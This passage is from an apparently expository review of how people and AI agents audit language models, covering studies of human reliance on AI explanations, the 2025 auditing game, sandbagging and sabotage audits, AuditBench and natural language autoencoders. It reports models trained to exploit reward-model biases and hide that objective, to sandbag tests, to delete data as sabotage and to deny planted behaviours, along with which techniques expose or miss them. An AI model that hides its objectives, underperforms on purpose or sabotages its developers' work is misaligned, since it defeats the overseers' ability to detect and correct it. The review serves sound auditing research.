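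Missing steps were also the most common flaw in reasoning that six AI models produced without any tampering. The same models caught only 30% to 68% of missing steps, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. A prompt that asked specifically about missing steps raised the detection rate to 90% but produced false alarms on half of the sound cases. A prompt that described all three kinds of flaw was better at separating flawed cases from sound ones, with a detection rate of 79% and false alarms on 20% of the sound cases.

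A confident tone seems to make readers less critical. When the reasoning used words such as "definitely" and "obvious", 40.5% of people reported an error, compared with 50.4% when it used words such as "might" and "perhaps". These percentages appear to include people who saw sound reasoning, so some of the difference may come from fewer people reporting errors that weren't there.

The layout of the reasoning may also matter. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested 50 people on solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, some with one planted error. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people found 95.5% of the errors and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the correct solutions. When the model wrote a plan before carrying it out, they found 57.1% and wrongly flagged 19.2%, yet slightly more people preferred this format.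 The study was small, and the researchers could plant errors in the factual problems in only two of the formats, so the exact figures matter less than the mismatch between preference and accuracy.

Finding an incorrect step is easier than working out which steps influenced the answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which step in a reasoning trace had affected a later one, and determined the correct answers by measuring the effect of changing the text. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that far fewer steps affected the answer when the question contained a cue, even if the model would have given the same answer without it. So a trace can look like a careful argument even when much of it had no effect on the answer.

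### Sources, contradictions and warnings

An explanation is more useful to readers if they can compare it with something else. After watching people use ChatGPT, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment in which 308 people answered obscure factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, attributed to an imaginary model called Theta. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

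| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People who saw neither explanations nor sources agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with both kinds of answer. The increase was larger for right answers, but the difference was not significant. People rated the justifications for wrong and right answers about equally (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7). Sources also raised agreement with right answers. Unlike explanations, they clearly lowered agreement with wrong answers when shown alone.

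The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. People who open sources may be more careful, so the links may not account for the whole difference. The sources were real and mostly accurate, whereas a chatbot may cite pages that don't support its claims.

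Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained evidence against the answer. For example, Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million, about half of South America's 430 million. People still agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance, so other features of those three questions could have contributed to the difference.

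Warnings are easier to add to a model's answer than sources. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer difficult law-school admission questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants gave their own answer, saw advice from GPT-4o with its reasoning, then answered again. One group saw the ordinary advice. A second saw it with a one-sentence reminder to verify the information, and a third saw it with highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was high. The fourth group saw reasoning that led towards an answer without stating it.

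Half of the advice on the law-school questions was wrong. The table covers the cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Form of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| With unsure words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 |

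Highlighting uncertain words and leaving the answer unstated both made people more sceptical of all advice, much as the enforced pauses did in the meal experiment. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice (p = 0.04), and no intervention did so on the jars. The reminder was the same sentence every time, so it gave no information about which advice to doubt. It may have prompted people to check, but with three interventions and two tasks, one result at that level could also be chance. On the jars, leaving the answer unstated also nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first estimate.

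On the law-school questions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than after they made the right choice.

### When it is worth showing both sides

A two-sided explanation gives people a reason to doubt a model's answer, right or wrong. Whether such explanations are worth using depends on how often the model is wrong and how serious its mistakes are.

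In the exam study, people who saw explanations for both sides accepted 6.3 percentage points fewer of the model's right answers and 11.1 points fewer of its wrong ones than people who saw a one-sided explanation. If those rates held elsewhere, two-sided explanations would lead to more correct decisions than one-sided ones whenever the model was right less than about 64% of the time. They would lead to more correct decisions than the reasoning trace only if the model was right less than about half the time.

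Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. At the same rates, reviewers who saw both sides would catch about seven more errors than reviewers who saw the trace, but would also reject about 66 more right answers. Showing both sides would make sense only if missing an error was more than nine times as bad as rejecting a right answer. That may be true for a drug dose, but probably not for a film recommendation. These figures are only illustrative, because people who knew that the model was usually right would presumably accept more of its answers.

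The reader's prior knowledge also seems to matter. When Palod and colleagues' participants thought they might be able to solve a problem with more time, 64.0% of their judgments were correct with both sides and 47.4% with the answer alone. When they said they already knew the solution, 61.5% were correct with both sides and 80.0% with the answer alone. There were few such cases, so the evidence is weak, but people who can check an answer themselves may do better without a list of doubts about it.

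Bansal and colleagues found no significant benefit from explaining the AI's top two choices, which is a reason for caution. The comparison is loose because their explanations covered two competing answers rather than arguing for and against one, but their study was larger and much better able to detect a benefit.

The arguments against an answer may also be too general to help. One of the exam problems asked for the value of an integral, and R1 answered correctly. The arguments against its answer included that someone could have misapplied a symmetry rule or got a sign wrong in a later step. A person could make these mistakes on almost any such problem, and the text didn't identify any place where R1 had made one. A reader who can't do the calculation can't tell whether the objection applies. By contrast, an objection that Brazil's 213 million people are only half of South America's 430 million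 would let almost anyone reject Theta's answer in a few seconds.

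## The 2025 auditing exercise with human teams

In 2025, four teams of researchers investigated a model, and three of them found its hidden objective. They could examine the whole model, whereas someone who sees a single exam answer and its explanation can do little except accept or reject the answer. The result is encouraging, but it is hard to tell how much interpretability tools contributed to it.

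### The model and its secret

AI companies often train language models using a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human judges. The language model learns to write answers that score highly. If the reward model has a flaw, such as scoring flattering answers too highly, the language model can learn to exploit it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) call this a known problem in leading models and say it contributes to the models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

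*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers built an extreme version of the problem. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented research paper, attributed to the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases all reward models supposedly shared. Some of the biases were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others were dangerous, such as a dislike of answers that tell people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

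They held back the other five biases as a test. The model had only read about these, so if it exploited them too, it had probably learned to pursue high scores in general rather than 47 separate habits. In another test, the model read a news article about a new preference held by either reward models or someone else, such as an academic reviewer. During training, the model's tendency to favour reward models' preferences over those of others grew by 11 percentage points.

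The model's concealment of its objective also fitted that objective. According to one of the 52 biases, reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour, so a model that pursues high scores has a reason to deny such effects.

An auditor could fairly easily notice the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to an unsuitable recipe or putting needless decimals in a number. The objective behind these habits is much harder to find, because there is no reference to reward models in a recipe.

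### Why this was not like a user study

The teams' methods included SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. But their task also differed from the earlier experiments in ways unrelated to these tools.

As in most user studies, the organisers knew the right answer, but here the teams were very unlikely to guess it. A model could have countless hidden objectives, so a team that named the right one had almost certainly found evidence of it. In a study that asks people to accept or reject a model's advice, someone who tosses a coin will be right half the time.

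The teams could also investigate freely and follow up leads, whereas Bansal and colleagues' participants spent about 17 seconds on each review. Anthropic gives an example from an AI agent it later built for such audits. Using interpretability tools, the agent found signs that a model recommended bottled water too often, so it tested the model and confirmed the pattern. A wrong lead would have wasted only a little of the agent's time. Even a tool that is often wrong can be useful when its leads can be checked quickly, like Fok and Weld's imaginary image program, which was right only 10% of the time but whose answers anyone could check.

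The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, since their task was to work out what. Overseers don't usually get that warning, and in Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog-breed classifiers, people rejected the faulty model only if they had both a suitable explanation and a warning.

The auditing exercise also didn't test how often auditors would wrongly condemn a good model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, contrast it with their own game, in which the organisers could include harmless models designed to look suspicious. The auditing exercise measured how often auditors caught a bad model, but that alone doesn't show how well they can tell bad models from good ones.

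### How much the interpretability tools contributed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that several teams succeeded and some of them used interpretability tools productively. We can't tell from this how they would have done without the tools, because several methods were available together and nobody assigned the methods to teams at random.

Four teams would have been too few to compare results with and without the tools. Suppose the organisers had given the tools to two teams at random, and only those two had succeeded. Even that result, the clearest possible, would happen by chance one time in six. The overall success rate is also very uncertain, since three successes in four attempts give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99%.

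Simpler methods could also extract the hidden objective. One technique asks the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, in the hope that it has learned to conceal its objective only in its replies. Another gives the model an unfinished passage to continue, such as one that says an assistant keeps putting chocolate in recipes and stops just before naming the root cause. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues report that on Anthropic's model, the first technique revealed information about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%.

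Samples are easy to generate, so an auditor can make up for these low rates by drawing many. If the samples are independent, 20 attempts with the second technique have a 91% chance of producing at least one revealing answer. The auditor would still have to pick it out from the others. But if a few dozen text completions can expose the objective, a team that used an SAE might well have succeeded without it.

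### AI agents investigate the same model

Anthropic gave AI agents the same challenge in July 2025, partly because researchers can repeat an agent's investigation with and without a given tool. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many raised the rate to 42%. This is a smaller improvement than it seems, because four agents with independent 13% chances would include at least one success 43% of the time. So either the agents tended to fail in the same way, or the system that pooled their findings often missed the right answer. Anthropic also used the model in this challenge while developing the agents, so the rates may not reflect how they would do on an unfamiliar model.

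Anthropic concluded that interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to success. But the interpretability result depended on the data used to train the SAE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the July 2025 agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the planted documents, but failed with one trained on data without those documents. They worry that the first SAE was essentially a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

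The human teams' SAE had the same advantage, because Anthropic had trained it on the planted documents too. A company auditing its own model can train an SAE on the model's training data, but it can also search that data directly. An outside auditor may be unable to do either.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later ran newer agents on the same model. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the planted documents, often found the documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model". Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they expected the problem to come from the later stages and mostly looked there.

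An SAE trained only on generic data did not reliably help these agents. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but the agents' reports cited no feature for reward-model bias. Natural language autoencoders did better and enabled some agents to succeed without any training data.

### The open replication

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a similar model that anyone can study. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public, on the same planted documents. Then, using pairs of answers to the same question, they trained it to prefer the answer that exploited more of the biases.

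The model still confessed readily. When a user asked why it had restated a percentage as odds and recommended documentaries, it attributed both habits to biases in reward models and cited the Oxford study. The researchers therefore had Claude come up with ways to extract a confession, and trained the model to prefer answers that kept the secret. Afterwards, it described the same habits as its way of being helpful. It almost never confessed under automated questioning, even when the questioner knew the secret. The two techniques that had worked on Anthropic's model also failed on this one.

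The researchers then tried a standard SAE that had not been trained on the planted documents. They added up each feature's activity at the point where the model begins its reply, over many prompts, and examined the 20 most active features. One of these, feature 30277, was active when the model gave a country's population in brackets, used needless decimals, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. It was also active on descriptions of the biases in the planted documents. This suggests that the model had linked these apparently unrelated habits internally.

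An auditor could use such a hint, because it suggests that the habits have a common cause. But in the original Llama model, the same feature was active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms and discussions of machine learning. A label based on that text would probably not make anyone think of reward models. Unlike an auditor, the researchers also already knew the secret and used prompts from the model's own training to find the feature.

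Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did not run an auditing game, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective. A generic SAE later failed to help Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' agents, which supports this doubt, although that study used a different model and SAE.

### Later games with human auditors

Two later games included harmless models, so they could also test for false alarms. In one, run by Taylor and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, a team of three or four people looked for models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on tests than they could. Two of the five models were sandbagging. The other three were harmless, but the organisers could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

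The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than expected from random guessing. They flagged one of the two sandbagging models and all three harmless ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

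The probes detected deception in one of the sandbagging models, and Taylor and colleagues rate them as more effective than methods that use only text. But harmless habits such as double negatives also set them off, and the auditors found the results hard to interpret and check. The evidence from different methods conflicted, and the auditors relied too much on transcripts. The researchers tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew the answers. The SAEs showed some promise, but there was no strong evidence that they would have changed the outcome.

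In the other game, the auditor faced models that weren't trained to hide what they were doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models. A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

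The agent's overall report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but these were lost among thousands of others, many of which described milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. This is good evidence that a person can add to an automated audit, at least when the model's own words and actions reveal the sabotage. Neither game compared people who had interpretability tools with people who didn't.

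### The missing controlled trial

As of early December 2026, a search found no controlled trial that gave interpretability tools to some human auditors and withheld them from others. The closest experiment with people tested what they learned about language models, not whether they could audit one.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a website where non-experts can try two interpretability techniques. The logit lens translates the activations at each layer into the words they come closest to, so users can see how a prediction develops across layers. Activation patching copies an activation from one prompt into another to see whether the output changes. For example, a user can copy an activation from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum, and the model will output that the Colosseum is in Paris.

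Of the 61 participants, 32 used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, an interactive tool that teaches how language models are built. The difference between the two groups' scores on a knowledge test was inconclusive. PatchLens users were much more likely to try prompts of their own (21 of 32, compared with 1 of 29), so the tool encouraged people to explore. The study can't show whether exploring would help them find a flaw.

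An earlier workshop with 13 philosophy students suggests that it can be hard to tell what a finding from inside a model implies about its general behaviour. A student looking for gender stereotypes gave a model the pairs "king: queen" and "actor: actress", followed by "pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly at several intermediate layers, but the model's final answer began with "co", presumably for "copilot". The student had found an intriguing lead but was unsure how to draw firm conclusions from it.

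*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) describes a controlled comparison of evidence for auditors, but the auditor was a small language model. It wrote reports on 60 passages from AI policies and laws. Some reports drew on notes about the passage, some on readings of another model's internal activity as it processed the passage, and some on both. Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5.

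| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal readings | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

In Yoo's table, higher scores are better except in the last column. Adding internal readings to the notes made the reports slightly more useful but also led to more misuse of evidence in all 60 cases. The comparison puts interpretability tools at a disadvantage, because the auditor could learn what a policy said by reading it. In an audit for a hidden objective, the transcripts may not contain the answer.

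Yoo also included a control similar to the random highlights in the hotel-review experiment. Yoo gave the auditor internal readings from a different passage without telling it. The auditor cited almost as many pieces of evidence as it did with genuine readings (9.65 versus 10.13 per report). Of the 60 reports, 39 were largely correct about the policy but seriously misused the evidence, and only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. A reader who judged these reports by their conclusions or number of citations would probably not have noticed that the readings were irrelevant. A trial with human auditors should include a similar control.

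A trial comparing teams with and without interpretability tools would be expensive if each team could investigate only one model. If the tools raised the share of teams that succeed from 50% to 75%, researchers would need nearly 60 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results.

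A study would need fewer people if each auditor investigated several models and had the tools for a randomly chosen half of them. Researchers could then compare each auditor's results with and without the tools, so differences in skill between auditors would matter less. They would need many models with different hidden flaws, such as the 56 that Sheshadri and colleagues released with *AuditBench*. But the flaws would still be artificial, and *Would this change your answer?* cautions that a tool's benefit on planted behaviours may not carry over to ones that arise naturally.

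## AuditBench, a comparison of auditing tools on 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench in March 2026 to compare auditing tools by giving them to an AI agent one at a time. It contains 56 models with planted flaws, whereas the human teams in 2025 had one model to investigate.

### How the benchmark works

AuditBench covers 14 behaviours. Some are obvious, such as constantly flattering the user. Others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model gives nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic, and another leans towards Russia's interests when discussing policy.

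The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. They trained some models on sample conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and others on invented documents about an assistant that had it. They then trained every model, by either a weaker or a stronger method, not to admit the behaviour when asked. These combinations give four training recipes for each of the 14 behaviours, or 56 models.

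Without the concealment training, models confessed on about 51% of test prompts if they had been trained on documents and about 9% if they had been trained on conversations. After the stronger version of the concealment training, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the model under study, and in 12 of the 13 tool sets it had one additional tool. It audited every model 16 times with every tool set, for a total of 11,648 audits. At the end of each audit it submitted up to ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour.

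Seven of the additional tools were black-box. They used three techniques, two of them from the 2025 exercise: having the model write the user's message and having it continue an unfinished passage. In the third, called prefilling, the agent wrote the opening words of the model's reply. All three also came in an assisted version, for six tools in total, in which a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results. The seventh tool gave the agent summaries of 50 test conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, had already run with the model.

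The five white-box tools were activation oracles, SAE features, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations to push its replies towards a trait such as honesty.

### Which tools helped

The agent found the planted behaviour in about 37% of audits using conversation alone, and in over 50% using the best black-box tools. The researchers later found that an error in the training data had led some models to write the user's next message after finishing their own reply. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments, and the overall findings did not change. The table shows the main results from the corrected run.

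| Tool added to conversation | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, unassisted | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The helper model made the difference. Without it, the same three techniques were no better than conversation alone.

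White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, those trained on documents with the weaker concealment. On these, the agent succeeded 40.2% of the time with conversation alone and 46.9% on average with the five white-box tools. One of the five, honesty steering, did 11 points worse than conversation alone, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. But assisted text completion reached 86.6% on the same models. On models with the stronger concealment, the agent did three to four points worse on average with white-box tools than without them.

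Text completion probably worked so well because these models had learned their behaviour from documents, and a model given an unfinished passage tends to write more of the same. Text completion reached 82.6% on document-trained models even with the stronger concealment. On conversation-trained models with the same concealment, nine of the 12 tools did worse than conversation alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

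The average success rate across all tool sets ranged from 51.3% on the easiest kind of model to 22.2% on the hardest. This 29-point gap is larger than the 22.5 points that the best tool added to conversation alone.

### One behaviour that interpretability tools exposed

Activation oracles helped a lot with one of the easier models, which expressed scepticism about regulating AI when it discussed specific AI laws. In Sheshadri and colleagues' first set of results, the agent never discovered this through conversation alone, but it did in 88% of audits with an oracle.

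The SAE also gave clues to this behaviour, and how it did so is easier to follow. It listed the features that were most active as the model processed 50 general prompts, with labels including "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks". The agent guessed that the model had unusual opinions about regulation, questioned it about AI policy and found that it was biased against regulation of AI specifically. In the corrected run, the agent succeeded in eight of 16 audits with the SAE, compared with one of 16 with conversation alone.

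This is good evidence that a feature label can give an investigator a useful idea. It is weaker evidence that auditors need access to a model's internals, because assisted text completion and assisted prefilling each exposed the same behaviour in 15 of 16 audits. The researchers had also tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one, so the tools may do less well on an unfamiliar model. All 12 had the weaker concealment training, which may partly explain why white-box tools worked better on models with that training.

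No white-box tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. But when the agent had the model write user messages with the helper's assistance, some of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. With the weaker concealment, the agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits when the model had learned it from documents and in 14 of 16 when the model had learned it from conversations.

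### From evidence to the right answer

AuditBench also tested each tool without the agent, by running it on a fixed set of prompts and asking a language model that knew the planted behaviour whether the output pointed to it. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent often tried an effective tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation, and it never used unassisted text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. When it had the unassisted version, it succeeded only about 15% of the time on document-trained behaviours that the assisted version reliably exposed. It also used prefilling badly, often starting the model's reply with words the model would probably have chosen anyway. The assisted tools avoided these problems because the helper model wrote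 many varied prompts at once.

Other tools produced false leads. Under honesty steering, models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. This is probably why the agent did so much worse with honesty steering than with no additional tool.

Petri's summaries were accurate more often, but they drew the agent away from questions it would otherwise have asked. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with no additional tool, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. The agent found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits with conversation alone, but in 37 of 64 with the summaries. The summaries helped with models that deferred to users who were wrong, raising successes from 17 to 41 out of 64. A tool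 with a small average effect can therefore make some flaws easier to find and others harder.

The agent also sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. It missed one model's habit of cheating on programming problems, although an SAE label suggested it. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for an attempt to please the user.

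This part of the gap is hard to avoid, because evidence is much easier to recognise for someone who already knows the answer. The judge only had to decide whether a label about programming formats fitted a known habit of cheating on programming problems. The agent had to work out the habit while sorting through many other labels. Developers will therefore tend to overrate a tool if they judge it by rereading its output after they know the flaw.

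### What the scores measure

The scoring was generous, since one correct guess out of ten counted as success and wrong guesses carried no penalty. A list of ten common faults of language models, written without any investigation, might include flattery, agreeing with users' mistakes, self-promotion and invented citations. If the judge accepted those descriptions, the list would succeed on 16 of the 56 models, or 29%. The differences between tools are therefore more informative than the success rates. An overseer who received ten guesses would also have to work out which, if any, was true.

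Like the 2025 exercise, the benchmark has no sound models, so it can't measure false alarms. The 16 audits of each model give a fairly precise success rate for that model, but the benchmark covers only 14 behaviours, so a tool that does well on these could do badly on others.

Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used seven of the smaller models that accompany the benchmark, built on Qwen3-14B, after filtering them by how clearly each showed its planted behaviour compared with the original Qwen. The Llama models behind the main results all showed their behaviours more than the original Llama did, but it still makes sense to check that a flaw is clearly present before blaming a tool for missing it.

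Kane and colleagues distinguished the seven models from the original Qwen by training a small part of each on examples of a related behaviour. The models that already had the hidden tendency learned the related behaviour more easily. An auditor could use this method only to test a suspicion they already had.

Another limitation is that the investigator was an AI. It may have underused tools because of its own weaknesses, and a more capable agent might write varied prompts without a helper. The results are therefore better evidence about which tools suited this agent than about which would suit a human overseer.

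### How the planting changes the result

In AuditBench, the agent's success depended heavily on the training recipe, but the researchers didn't ensure that each recipe produced an equally strong behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*, a study of 61 small models. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

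The habits were still much easier to find in some models than in others. One of the more realistic methods, blending the habit into a model's original training data, usually produced models whose habits were among the hardest to find. Habits were also hard to find in models that had learned them second-hand, by training on the outputs of another model with the habit. With activation oracles, an AI investigator identified the habit 16.3% of the time in these second-hand models, compared with 41.1% in models that had learned it directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data has an unnatural style that makes a planted habit easier to detect, and that second-hand models don't pick up this style.

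Apart from that, the researchers found few general rules. The ranking of the methods from easiest to hardest depended on the habit and the underlying model. Earlier work had found that mixing unrelated text into the training data made a planted flaw harder to detect. With activation oracles, mixing in unrelated text made the habit harder to find in only two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

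The tools generally did best when they could compare a model with an earlier version, from before the flaw was planted, which an outside auditor may not have. The models in this study were tiny and their planted habits harmless, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models with dangerous flaws. Still, the results are a good reason not to trust a tool that has succeeded on only one kind of planted flaw.

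How much a tool can add also depends on how the model explains its own decisions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules. For example, a model might receive ten facts about a request but base its decision only on the level of oversight, whether logging was on and the estimated risk. Some models learned to explain their real rule, some learned no explanation, and the rest learned to confidently cite irrelevant facts. An AI investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

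When a model explained its rule truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When it gave no explanation or a misleading one, methods that measured how sensitive the decision was to each fact improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected which facts were in the request rather than which determined the decision.

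Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can contribute. Let *D* be the decisions the investigator has seen, *V* the model's explanation, *X* a new request, *Y* the model's decision on it and *W* the tool's output. Then:

gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √[ ½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) ]

Here *I* is the amount of information that the tool's output gives about the new decision beyond what the investigator already has. If a truthful explanation reveals the whole rule, *I* is zero and no tool can help. Something similar may have happened with AuditBench's document-trained models. If a few unfinished passages can elicit the planted behaviour, reading activations can add little.

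Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of the *Pando* models that had learned no explanation. These were worse at general conversation than the original model, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. Retraining them with a different method restored much of what they had lost. The logit lens also improved most on the models whose general abilities improved most.

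Wang and colleagues then had an AI agent audit 163 models with planted medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. The agent found this racial bias more easily than the gender or age biases. All three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias, but honesty steering made it worse at finding the age bias. Without the white-box tools, the agent did best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79).

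A bias was sometimes easier to find in less damaged models and sometimes harder. A white-box tool found more of the racial bias in models that kept more of their medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models that remained better at conversation. Though these are only correlations, they suggest that researchers can't simply adjust a tool's score for the damage.

Planted flaws can also be used to train a tool. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then used them to train a small add-on that makes a model describe its own behaviour. With the add-on, AuditBench's agent succeeded in 59% of audits. In the benchmark's first results, the next-best tool had reached 53% and the best white-box tool 44%. But assisted text completion reached 58% in the corrected run, so the add-on's lead may be very small.

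The researchers also applied the add-on to the open replication of the model from the 2025 exercise. With the add-on, the model's answers acknowledged 16 of its 52 biases, compared with two without it, but never stated the objective behind them.

The add-on works best on behaviours that a model acquires after the version used to train the add-on. Shenoy and colleagues tested what happens when that version already has the behaviour, using two behaviours from AuditBench. The share of replies that described the behaviour correctly fell from 22% to 8% for one and from 26% to 10% for the other. An overseer who has only the finished model would face this harder case.

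## Natural language descriptions of a model's internal state

In AuditBench, the agent sometimes missed a model's flaw even when it had an SAE label pointing to the flaw. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) could spare auditors from interpreting such labels, because they describe each activation in a few short passages of English. Anthropic uses them to examine Claude models before release. The descriptions are easy to read, but many of their statements are false.

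### How an NLA works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* where its prompt would normally have a word, and writes a description *z*. The other copy, the reconstructor (AR), reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. The researchers train both on many activations to make the average rebuilding error as small as possible:

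*L* = E ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

Training directly moves the reconstructor's output closer to *h*. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, becoming more likely to write the kind of description that lets the reconstructor rebuild the activation accurately.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − *L* / E ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A program that always outputs the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. If outputting the average gives an error of 10 and the NLA gives an error of 3, the NLA explains 70% of the variance. The NLAs in the paper reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

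### Why the text doesn't have to be true or readable

Neither formula includes a term for whether the text is true or in English. If the verbalizer wrote "chocolate" for every medical text and the reconstructor learned to read "chocolate" as medical, the error could be just as small. In some of the researchers' early experiments, the text did become garbled even as the score rose.

To keep the text readable, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 list what a language model would have to use in snippets of text to predict the next words. They trained the verbalizer to write such summaries from activations and the reconstructor to turn the summaries into activations. This training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the joint training that followed, a penalty discouraged the verbalizer from drifting away from this style. The verbalizer therefore learned to write by imitating another model's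 guesses, which were based only on the text, not on activations.

The researchers also tested whether the two copies had developed a private code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with the altered versions, so it seems to have relied on the ordinary meaning of the words. This doesn't show that the descriptions are accurate, because the changes preserve a description's meaning whether or not it is true.

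### The model that answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case that Anthropic's researchers examined, the model replied in Russian to an English message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even at points before the word "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

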